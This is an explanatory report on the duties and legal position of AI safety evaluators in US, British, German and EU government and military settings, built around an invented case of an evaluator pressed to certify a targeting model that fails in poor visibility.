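# What binds AI safety staff in government and defence programmes: professional codes, regulation and the chain of command

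## Who does AI safety work for governments and armed forces, and what could bind them?

AI safety staff are the people whose job is to find, measure, report or reduce the ways an AI system can fail or cause harm, whatever their title. Armed forces, ministries and state institutes all use them. A tester may measure how often a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. An official may review a chatbot before a department gives it to clerks, and a researcher may try to get dangerous chemistry information from a new commercial model. All of them have a superior who can give them instructions, and all work under laws, departmental rules and perhaps professional standards. These authorities can conflict, and it is not obvious which one prevails when they do.

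The definition is based on the work people do because job titles are a poor guide to it. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, likewise classifies its cyber workforce, including AI roles, by what a person does, "not their position titles". Titles also change quickly. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, President Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's chief AI office then became the Super Intelligence Office, with its programmes unchanged.

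It is hard to say how many people do this work. In late 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, listed questions that the US Department of Defense could not answer until it had fully defined and identified its AI workforce. AI safety staff are only part of that workforce. The public evidence is mostly American, with some from Britain, and includes little about how other armed forces staff this work.

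### The people and their employers

Some AI safety staff serve in uniform. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) describes a new specialty, 49B, which took its first volunteers from January 2026. These officers will build, deploy and maintain AI systems, and the Army hopes they will help commanders decide faster. The announcement does not mention looking for faults, so a 49B officer counts as AI safety staff only for any time spent on that. This may be a large part of the job, since the person who maintains a system is often the first to see it fail.

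Civilian officials do similar work in the same buildings. In 2026 USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, advertised for a "Data and AI Risk & Ethics Specialist" at Fort Meade, Maryland. The specialist looks for poisoned data, bias and model failure, proposes remedies and reports to leadership. Applicants need a degree in mathematics, statistics or actuarial science, or an equivalent mix of coursework and experience, and must gain a certification under the department's workforce framework within six months. They also need a security clearance, and they can lose the job if they lose it. The vacancy lists the department's own AI ethical principles among the standards candidates should know how to apply, but it does not require a professional licence.

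State AI institutes also employ civilians, but they usually study commercial models rather than weapons. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

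The state pays some people who do this work only indirectly. Contractors supply analysis, data and test tools. Researchers at AI companies become involved when their employers supply AI to the government. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" under its contract.

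Government testers and industry suppliers are also not separate groups, because a single company can do both kinds of work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, a private AI company, has produced a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a Scale product, Defense Llama, among the systems that companies have demonstrated for military command and targeting. This overlap does not imply anything improper.

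Three employment groups matter in determining what binds these people: uniformed personnel, civil servants and company employees. Institute staff mostly belong with the civil servants, and contractors with the company employees.

A soldier is subject to military law, so disobeying a lawful order can be a crime, and a soldier cannot resign immediately to avoid one. A civil servant who refuses an instruction can leave, and risks discipline, a worse posting or dismissal, but not normally prosecution. A company employee takes instructions from the company. A colonel who dislikes the employee's findings usually cannot give them orders directly, but the colonel's department can complain to the employer, let the contract lapse or withdraw the employee's security clearance. Losing clearance may have the same effect as dismissal for someone whose whole job is classified.

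The Pentagon's office for operational testing oversees trials of weapons of every kind, with or without AI. All three groups worked for it in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The order allowed for 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, so the military share could rise from about an eighth of the office to about a third.

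Contractors had seven days, unless the office's leaders asked for a review. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the Institute for Defense Analyses as running a federally funded research centre that gave the office analytical support. The institute received a notice ending all its tasks for the office. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* describes how the institute's president told staff.

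The stated purpose was to remove redundant functions, and nothing in these accounts shows that anyone lost a job over a particular test result. But the memorandum affected three groups of people differently, and anyone in that office deciding whether to write an unwelcome report would now know which group was easiest to remove.

### Three sources of obligation

An AI evaluator's duties can come from three places.

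One thing that could bind these staff is their profession. A professional code is a statement of duties issued by a body of practitioners rather than by an employer. Statisticians, engineers and computer scientists have such codes. It is doubtful, though, that AI safety work is a profession in the way medicine is, with a body that can keep people out.

Law and departmental policy could also bind evaluators. Both reach them as written rules, but they differ in who can change them. A legislature makes statutes, which no commander can waive at will, while the department can rewrite its own policy. The AI ethical principles in the Fort Meade vacancy are departmental policy, and the defence work role behind the post, DoD's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, includes measuring whether AI tools comply with them. Relying on those principles against the department may work well until somebody senior amends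 them.

The last source is the commander or manager. In armed forces, the chain of command is the line of authority through which orders pass and responsibility is assigned. Civilian organisations have a similar line with fewer levels. At CAISSI, it has become uncertain who staff answer to. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. If these accounts are right, the people directing the centre's work changed although its formal position did not.

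Professional codes, regulation and the chain of command usually call for the same conduct. An accurate test report meets a statistician's professional standards, complies with test policy and is what a sensible commander wants, since the commander's own troops will have to use the system. Someone could work in military AI testing for years without having to ask which obligation comes first.

An evaluator's duties can conflict when a deadline is close, the policy is vague, and the evaluator thinks a superior's decision is wrong. Medicine calls this dual loyalty, a conflict between a practitioner's duty to a profession or the public and the duty to an employer or commander. Army doctors have long faced it. AI evaluators have far less established custom to guide them, and their job descriptions do not settle the conflict. The Pentagon's role description for testers, DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation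 Specialist*, includes recommending and reporting but lists no power to stop a system.

### Four tests for a binding norm

Here, a norm counts as binding only if it meets all four tests below. Comparing an order with a code of ethics requires a stricter definition than usual, since a company calls its principles binding because it means to keep them, and a lawyer calls a treaty binding although no court may ever enforce it. The tests were made for this comparison and do not come from any statute or code.

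1. The duty is definite enough that a person could breach it.
2. It applies whether or not the person signed up to it.
3. Somebody can punish a breach.
4. A person who complies has protection from the employer.

The first test rules out more than one might expect. "Use AI responsibly" fails it because nobody can be caught breaking such a rule. Even a detailed policy can fail if it leaves a key term undefined. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for review after model updates but does not define what makes an update "substantial" enough to need fresh validation. An engineer who retrains a model and skips the new tests can always say that the change was minor.

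To pass the second test, a rule must bind people whether or not they have chosen to join an organisation. A professional society's code fails if it binds only members, who can escape it by resigning. Taking a job does not count as joining, so a rule that covers everyone who does the work passes, even though nobody forced them to do it.

The third test requires a specific person or body that can impose a penalty, such as a court, licensing board, disciplinary panel or employer. People fear public disapproval, but it is applied unevenly, and people doing classified work may never face it because the public doesn't hear about what they do.

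The fourth test matters because the question here is whether a norm holds in practice against an order. If a norm punishes breach but does not protect people who comply from their employer, an evaluator ordered to breach it faces a penalty either way. Many people will then choose the smaller or later penalty, which is seldom the one their commander controls. A lawyer could fairly object that, legally, a duty is still a duty when the person who keeps it suffers for it, and that plenty of ordinary law would fail this test.

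An ordinary lawful order, such as "Have the report on my desk by Friday", nearly always passes the same four tests. It is definite, it applies without the recipient's agreement, and there are penalties for ignoring it. Obeying it also normally protects the recipient from the employer, because the employer gave the order. Any professional norm meant to counter the chain of command has to pass these tests about as well.

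A norm that fails a test can still persuade people and help a worried official put an objection into words. The third and fourth tests are also matters of degree, since penalties can be rare and protection can be slow. When a norm only partly passes, it helps to say which part is missing.

### The evaluator case

Real disputes of this kind seldom become public, so this report uses an invented one. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group highly critical of military AI, complains that only the providers know the details of how such systems performed in evaluation.

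Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe "brittleness", the rapid loss of performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data. They give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The example is a hypothetical from a position paper, supported partly by civilian research on automated driving, but brittleness itself is well documented. They also describe institutional pressure not to challenge flawed AI outputs. Staff at the Pentagon's test office told GAO that the 2025 cuts had left them with more programmes than before, or with programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

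In this case, an evaluator is testing a model that supports targeting. The model marks possible military vehicles in drone video and ranks them for a human operator, who decides what to do. It performs well in clear daylight, but in fog, dust and smoke it misses military vehicles and marks some civilian ones as military.

The evaluator has seen this failure in poor-visibility trials, but there have been too few to say how often it would occur in the field. The AI Now Institute defines "fit for use" as meeting a defined set of measures and thresholds, and in this case nobody has set a threshold for poor visibility.

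A unit is waiting for the system. The evaluator's superior has read the results and has not asked anyone to change them, but asks the evaluator to sign a statement that the model is fit for use.

The evaluator may be an army captain, a civil servant or an engineer on the supplier's payroll. Everything else stays the same.

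## When must these staff obey an order, and when may they refuse?

Whether the evaluator may refuse depends on the evaluator's legal status and on what the superior wants. The superior might want a false statement, for example that the model met its requirements in fog when the trials showed it did not. More likely, the superior would want an honest but weak statement, which mentions that the model did worse in fog, dust and smoke and that there were few trials, but still concludes that the model is fit for use. Or the superior might get somebody else to sign and tell the evaluator to keep preparing the model for the unit.

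American, British, German and EU law all give the evaluator good grounds for refusing the false statement. They give much less support for refusing the weak one, and very little to someone who wants to stop work. The rules on obedience apply to the captain and the civil servant, but not to the company engineer, who is outside military command.

### American service members

Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute on discipline in the US armed forces, make disobedience a crime. Article 90 applies when a service member wilfully disobeys a lawful command that a superior commissioned officer addressed to them. The penalty in peacetime can reach five years' confinement. Breaking a regulation or a standing order is not enough, as Judge Ryan explained in *United States v. Ranney*, a 2009 decision of the highest military appeals court. Article 92 covers those breaches.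 According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Article 92(1) covers general orders, such as one from the secretary of the Army, and Article 92(2) covers other orders.

If a colonel tells the captain to sign by Friday, Article 90 applies. A general regulation on how to test AI would bind the captain through Article 92. Civilians run many test offices, but a civilian cannot give an Article 90 command. If the captain defied a civilian, a prosecutor would probably have to charge dereliction of duty, a separate offence under Article 92.

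Military courts presume that an order is lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an executive order that supplements the code, anyone who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so "at the peril of the subordinate". A military judge decides at trial whether the order was lawful, long after the soldier had to choose whether to obey. According to UCMJ Defense's *What to Know About Obeying an Unlawful Military Order*, a law firm's guide, an order keeps the presumption only if it relates to military duty, respects the recipient's statutory and constitutional rights, and requires or forbids a specific act. An order to sign a test report easily meets these conditions.

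Under the manual, the presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. Another Lawfare article points out that the code does not define an unlawful order. The code also does not make obeying one an offence in itself, although officers have a strong professional norm against doing so. A soldier who obeys is liable for any crime the order led to. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, quotes rule 916(d), which makes acting under orders a defence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under this standard, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering Vietnamese civilians at My Lai.

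Under these rules, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless its illegality was obvious, but one who refuses a lawful order generally has no defence in having sincerely believed it was unlawful. Obeying is therefore the safer choice when there is real doubt about an order, as there is in most disagreements about an AI test.

The false statement is the easy part of the captain's case. Article 107 of the same code makes it a crime to sign an official document that one knows to be false, with intent to deceive. An order to do so is an order to commit a crime, so the captain may refuse it.

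An order to sign the honest but weak statement is probably lawful, because without a threshold for poor visibility a judge would have no fixed measure for calling "fit for use" untrue. If the statement reads "in my judgement the model is fit for use" and the captain believes it isn't, the captain's best argument for refusing is that it misreports that belief. But the colonel can remove the problem by changing the wording to "the programme office considers the model fit for use". The captain would then have to sign or risk a charge.

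An order to keep working on the model is also ordinarily lawful. The captain would have to show that the work itself was criminal, and a poor result in fog does not prove that. An officer in doubt can ask a military lawyer before the deadline, but a favourable opinion does not bind the judge who later hears the case.

### Why breaching a professional code does not make an order unlawful

Suppose a captain belongs to a statistical society whose code requires members to report uncertainty, and a colonel orders the captain to write a summary without the error margins. Obeying would breach the code, but the order could still be lawful.

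An order is unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution, a statute or a lawful order from higher up, or if the person giving it lacks the authority. Conflict with a statisticians' society's code does not by itself make an order unlawful, because the society has no power to make rules for the armed forces. UCMJ Defense says a person's "conscience, religion, or personal philosophy" cannot excuse disobedience. A court might give more respect to a code agreed by thousands of practitioners than to a personal philosophy, but that would not change the code's legal status.

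The firm's guide cites *United States v. New* (2001), which concerned Michael New, an Army medic who refused to wear United Nations insignia. He argued in detail that the deployment was illegal, but the courts upheld his conviction. The case gives some idea of how courts would treat a person's own carefully reasoned view that an order is illegal, though it did not involve professional ethics.

A code can still affect the result indirectly. Congress or the department can write one of the code's requirements into law or regulation. If a department-wide regulation required every test report to state its uncertainty, the colonel could not waive it, and the captain could cite the regulation as a lawful order from higher authority. A code can also serve as evidence. If every competent statistician would read a report without error margins as a claim of precision, that helps to show the report would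 deceive.

### The dispute over telling troops they can refuse

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, published a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain: "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have lowered his retired rank and pension. President Trump called the lawmakers' statements seditious, and prosecutors tried to charge them under a law against counselling insubordination, but a grand jury declined to indict (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay*, 2026).

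Kelly sued, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment as a violation of Kelly's freedom of speech. The government appealed. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reported that two of the three judges were plainly sceptical of the government at the hearing on 7 May. Judge Florence Pan called the right to disobey illegal orders "a textbook example taught at West Point and the Naval Academy". Judge Karen Henderson was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, since it could recall Kelly to duty and court-martial him. Other members of Congress told the court in a brief (McDowell, 2026) that they too had faced retribution for reminding troops of their duty to disobey illegal orders. *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), from the celebrity news site RadarOnline, reported on 14 September that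 the injunction still stood while the appeal continued.

The case gives a serving captain little protection. Leon's ruling concerns speech, relied on Kelly being retired, and does not widen the exception for patently illegal orders. The government's lawyer argued that Kelly's remarks, taken together with his other comments on military operations, were not "abstract legal education". He did not rest his case on the claim that soldiers must obey patently illegal orders.

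Kelly's advice is sound for an order to shoot prisoners but much less useful for a disputed test report, where the law is unclear and the captain bears the risk of misreading it. The dispute over that advice may also have made retired officers warier of advising serving ones, although Kelly has been winning so far.

### American civil servants

Civil servants, too, must generally obey an order first and complain afterwards. *Obey now, grieve later rule*, a law firm's guide for federal employees, calls the right to refuse "limited and rare". It allows exceptions for danger and irreparable harm, but these are narrow, and an evaluator at a desk in Maryland would struggle to use them on behalf of civilians abroad.

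Congress created a broader exception in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Under what is now 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), a manager may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would require them to break a law. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) describes the provision as an explicit rejection of "obey first, grieve later", and adds that employees had rarely invoked it.

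Timothy Rainey, who oversaw a State Department contract, said his supervisor ordered him to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. He refused because he believed this would break the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and he lost his contract duties in 2013. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, rejected his claim because it read "a law" to mean a statute, and he had relied on a regulation. Justia's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016) reports that the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, felt bound by the wording and agreed.

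Congress responded within a year or so with the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which extended the protection to any order that would require the employee to violate "a law, rule, or regulation". Midpage, a legal research service, notes that in the later *Fisher* case the board declined to apply the new wording to refusals made before the act. The change matters to AI safety staff because much of what governs their work is in regulations and directives. The department's AI ethical principles are a weaker basis for refusing an order, because few are definite enough for anyone to show that an order would require a violation.

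Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders* interprets the act broadly, saying that federal staff may refuse illegal orders and "arguably must". Its examples include a prosecutor told to lie to a court and a tax official told to release protected data. In both, the rule is clear and the employee would personally break it. For an AI evaluator, the rule may be unclear and someone else may be the one breaking it. Two cases involving defence engineers show how much these differences matter.

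Vaughn Standley worked for the Energy Department on satellite equipment that detects nuclear explosions. When his supervisor considered cutting off money for a new version, Standley opposed the idea. He relied on a 2008 statute that requires the Secretary of Defense to maintain the country's ability to detect nuclear explosions from space. He later missed a promotion and claimed retaliation. In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), the Federal Circuit rejected his claim because the statute placed the duty on the Secretary of Defense, not on Standley or his office. The statute also did not require this particular equipment, so the judges saw the dispute as a disagreement over policy. The decision sets no precedent, but its reasoning fits AI testing well. Rules on weapons testing often place the duty on a programme or a senior official, so an evaluator who invokes them may be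 told that the duty belongs to someone else.

Kenneth Pedeleose, an industrial engineer, worked for a Pentagon agency at a Lockheed Martin site. When his commander ordered him to answer questions in an internal investigation, he refused because he thought the investigation was illegal, and the agency suspended him for 30 days. The Federal Circuit found only "an unsupported subjective belief" behind his refusal (*Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, 2009). He was an unsympathetic test case, because the department's inspector general had already told him to cooperate and he had not let the investigator ask a single substantive question. The case also predates the 2017 extension, which changed which rules count but did not make an employee's own belief sufficient grounds for refusing.

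The statute's clause on disclosures protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that the information shows wrongdoing. Its clause on refusal has no such phrase, so a civil servant who makes an honest mistake about the law may be safer reporting an order than refusing it.

The provision does not cover some evaluators. The statute, as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform printed it in 2017, excluded policy-making posts and several agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The last of these analyses imagery for the armed forces, so its staff might test a model that finds vehicles in drone video.

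A civil servant whose post is covered can be fairly confident in refusing to make the false statement. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government, so obeying the order would mean breaking a law. To refuse to make the weak statement, the evaluator would need a rule that it breaks, such as a regulation requiring a minimum number of poor-visibility trials. Without such a rule, the dispute looks like Standley's.

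The evaluator may do better to object to the wording than to refuse to sign. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Turner v. Department of Agriculture* (2023), Calvin Turner, the head of a government payroll centre, was under pressure to sign an agreement priced at $5.9 million for services that he expected to cost $10.2 million. He told colleagues that this was illegal. Months later he signed a $6.3 million version that listed which services it covered and when they would end. The evaluator could likewise offer to sign that the model is fit for use in clear daylight but, given the fog trials, insufficiently tested for anything else. The evaluator might still face reprisals. Turner alleged that the department then reduced his signing authority, and the board considered his case as one about disclosure and sent it back for a further decision.

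A civil servant who simply wants to stop working on the model has the weakest case for refusing, because preparing a system that performs badly in fog does not by itself break a rule. The evaluator would usually have to continue, get a transfer or leave.

### British forces and officials

The British rule for service personnel resembles the American one. Section 12 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to disobey "a lawful command" intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Section 18 makes it an offence to make an official record that one knows to be false. A British captain could therefore refuse to make the false statement, because a command to commit an offence is not lawful. The act has no exception for commands that a professional body would condemn, so the captain would probably have to sign the weak statement and continue the work. A Ministry of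 Defence civilian deployed with troops abroad can also come under parts of the act, including the offence of breaking standing orders.

Other civil servants work under the Civil Service Code. The government issues this code to its own staff, so it is not a professional code in the sense used here. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives it a statutory basis, and it forms part of a civil servant's terms of employment. The part of the act that provides for the code does not cover staff of the intelligence agencies.

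The code's requirements on evidence suit an evaluator better than anything in the American refusal clause. Civil servants must "set out the facts and relevant issues truthfully" and must not "ignore inconvenient facts" when giving advice. An instruction to sign the false statement clearly conflicts with these duties. The weak statement is a borderline case because it mentions the failures in fog, so the superior can say that nobody has ignored them. If the superior wanted to move the failures to an annex that the unit will never read, the evaluator would have good grounds for complaint.

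A complaint goes first to a line manager or to an official whom the department has appointed to advise on the code. If the response is unsatisfactory, the civil servant can go to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body that can investigate and make recommendations but cannot cancel the instruction. The department must not penalise anyone for raising a concern, but this protection does not include a right to refuse. If the procedure fails and the civil servant still cannot carry out the instruction, then under the code they "will have to resign from the Civil Service".

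British civil servants must also not frustrate a policy by failing to act on a decision. Once a minister has properly decided to field the targeting model, an official who is worried about how it performs in fog can record the objection and ask for other work, but has no right to stay in the post without acting on the decision.

### Two rules that give more room

European Union officials have a wider exception in Article 21a of their Staff Regulations. An official who considers an order irregular, or likely to cause serious difficulties, must tell the immediate superior. If the superior confirms the order and the official finds the answer unreasonable, the official must write to the next level up. If that level confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is "manifestly illegal" or would "constitute a breach of the relevant safety standards". If the immediate superior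 says the matter is too urgent to refer upwards, the official must carry out the order, subject to the same two exceptions. Officials may not be penalised for raising the concern.

This rule treats safety standards separately from illegality, so an evaluator could refuse an order that broke a recognised safety standard without having to prove that anyone had committed a crime. It is an open question whether a standard for testing software would count.

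Without a threshold, though, the evaluator would struggle to name the standard that the weak statement breaches. The EU's AI Act would not supply one, since it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The article covers the EU's own officials, who do not command national armies, so it is better evidence that a government can write such an exception than that any armed force has accepted one.

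Under section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act, German federal officials who doubt that an order is lawful must object, a duty known as remonstration. They must raise the doubt at once with their immediate superior and, if the order stands, with the next superior. If the higher superior confirms the order, in writing if the official demands it, the official must carry it out and is freed from personal responsibility for its legality. The exceptions are orders to do something that violates human dignity or that the official can recognise as a crime or a regulatory offence.

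Remonstration would put the superior's name on the decision, but it would not let a German evaluator refuse the weak statement. In practice this may be more useful than a disputed right to refuse, because some superiors reconsider when they have to confirm an order in writing. Remonstration only covers legality, so an evaluator who thinks the statement is lawful but unwise has to use ordinary persuasion.

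Section 11 of the Soldiers' Act requires German soldiers to obey orders, but it is not disobedience to ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. An order that would involve a crime "must not be followed". American military law punishes the resulting crime but has no separate duty to disobey. An order to write a false test report could trigger the German duty to disobey, because German military criminal law punishes false official reports that have serious consequences, including danger to life.

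German law has also produced the closest thing to a precedent for refusing to continue the work. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep helping develop a military software system because he feared it would support the war in Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, ruling that the constitution protected his freedom of conscience.

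Pfaff objected to a war, not to the quality of the software. An evaluator who thinks six more fog trials are needed has a technical disagreement, and a German court would probably treat it as one. The evaluator's argument would be much closer to Pfaff's if they believed that fielding the model would kill civilians and could not in conscience help with it.

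## What do the rules for military AI require of safety staff?

The rules for military AI contain few duties that a specialist could personally breach, by signing the weak statement or otherwise. Most of the rules set out how a system should perform or what a commander must answer for, and senior officials can waive or rewrite nearly all of them.

### The 2020 principles

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, proposed by a board of outside advisers, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first applies to staff, who must use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. The other four mostly concern the technology. The department should reduce unintended bias, use methods and data that others can audit, test each system within well-defined uses, and be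 able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

An evaluator worried about how a system performs in fog would cite the reliability principle, which calls for testing in bad weather if the programme's defined uses include it. But the principle sets no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate, so a superior could reply that the few trials already held were enough.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of how the department carries out the principles, describes the documents that followed. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six tenets for putting the principles into practice. A 2022 plan then assigned 64 lines of effort to offices and organisations. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, describes the tenets as a memo, "not a department instruction", in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*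 (2026), an NPR story, but says the department has signalled that staff should implement them.

The review also surveyed officials on ten of 378 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the people running them could evidently depart from the tenets and tell an auditor that they had.

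### Directive 3000.09

The department first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It is more specific than the principles and assigns duties to particular officials. Weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them before fielding.

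The testing rules apply to the weapon and the organisation that builds it. A system must go through rigorous checks and realistic testing to show that it will work as expected in realistic operational environments. Fog, dust and smoke are plainly realistic, so the evaluator could use this rule to argue for more trials, and it offers a better argument than anything in the 2020 principles. If the superior still refused, the programme would probably be the one in breach. Similarly, Standley lost his case because the statute he relied on gave the duty to the Secretary of Defense.

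It is also unclear how much of the directive covers the evaluator's model. The approval process is for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, whereas this model only finds and ranks vehicles for a person to consider. The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, including those that cue targets for an operator, but a programme could classify its model as analysis software that isn't part of a weapon.

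The directive somewhat strengthens the 2020 principles by requiring AI in these weapons to conform to them. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War's (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the AI office to measure how quickly its leading projects deploy AI. He also told it to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which leaves at most a month to test them.

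The memorandum also redefines "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The 2020 principles covered judgement, testing and control. The new definition bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and requires models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, but he ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. In October, GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles. An evaluator can therefore still cite the principles, but a superior can cite the newer memorandum in reply.

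The "any lawful use" clause comes from the same passage. Hegseth gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put such language into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law allows, and it was central to the department's contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It matters to an evaluator employed by the supplier because the company could no longer use its usage policy to prohibit using the model in fog. The evaluator could still record that the model performs badly in fog, since a warning about performance does not forbid a use.

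The memorandum's most important provision for government testers is the "Barrier Removal Board", which the under secretary for research and engineering sets up. The board meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that phrase covers every American rule described so far, because Congress wrote none of them. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers or to hear from the testers whose requirements it sets aside.

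It is less clear how far Hegseth meant the board to cut testing. He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" several things, including data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, which many testers would welcome. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he saw testing rules as part of the problem.

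There is a reasonable case for such a board. Large departments accumulate duplicate reviews, delay can also lead to soldiers' deaths, and someone senior must be able to drop a requirement that no longer serves a purpose. But the board can also drop a rule just when it becomes inconvenient to the programme, which is a weakness from the evaluator's point of view.

### Memorandum 11 and the update of Directive 3000.09

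President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026, replacing a memorandum on the same subject President Biden issued in 2024. A framework accompanying Biden's memorandum had banned some uses of AI and required risk assessment and testing for others, although agencies' AI chiefs could waive many of those safeguards.

Memorandum 11 makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations in that paragraph are limited to censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. A separate paragraph on testing requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" and makes the whole "national security enterprise" responsible for them. Neither paragraph mentions the specialist who runs the tests.

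The memorandum defines some testing terms. "Robustness" means that a system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. The evaluator's model has a robustness problem by that definition. But the definition doesn't give a number for the required level, so a superior who considered the existing level good enough would not clearly be breaking a rule. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for White House review, and those methods could eventually supply the missing detail.

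Staff could not sue under the memorandum, because it creates no enforceable rights. Presidential orders usually include this disclaimer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum merely "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

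The president also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December the department had not publicly announced one. The order gives only a general direction for the new text, which must support AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The department must also review the directive every year.

The department may have finished the update without publishing it. In April 2026 it approved but did not disclose a new doctrine on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them. Even if the department does not publish a change to Directive 3000.09, a 2023 statute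 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

Meanwhile the department is building an organisation to field the weapons that the directive governs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, with no mention of testing. The plan also calls for "service-like authorities" from Congress. The existing services run their own test organisations, which raises the question of whether the new command will test the weapons it is under pressure to field.

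### Rules that do reach the individual

A software policy places the clearest duty on specialists. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved in August 2026 and that took effect on 8 September. Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code they produce with AI. They must treat such code as unverified, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

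A person can clearly breach this instruction. If a manager told a civil servant to merge an AI-written change to a safety-critical function without review, the civil servant could name the rule and explain how the order would break it. The instruction also covers automated tests, so an evaluator who has AI write a test script must check the script as carefully as hand-written code. But it governs how people write the software, and doesn't help to decide whether a properly reviewed vision model works well enough in fog.

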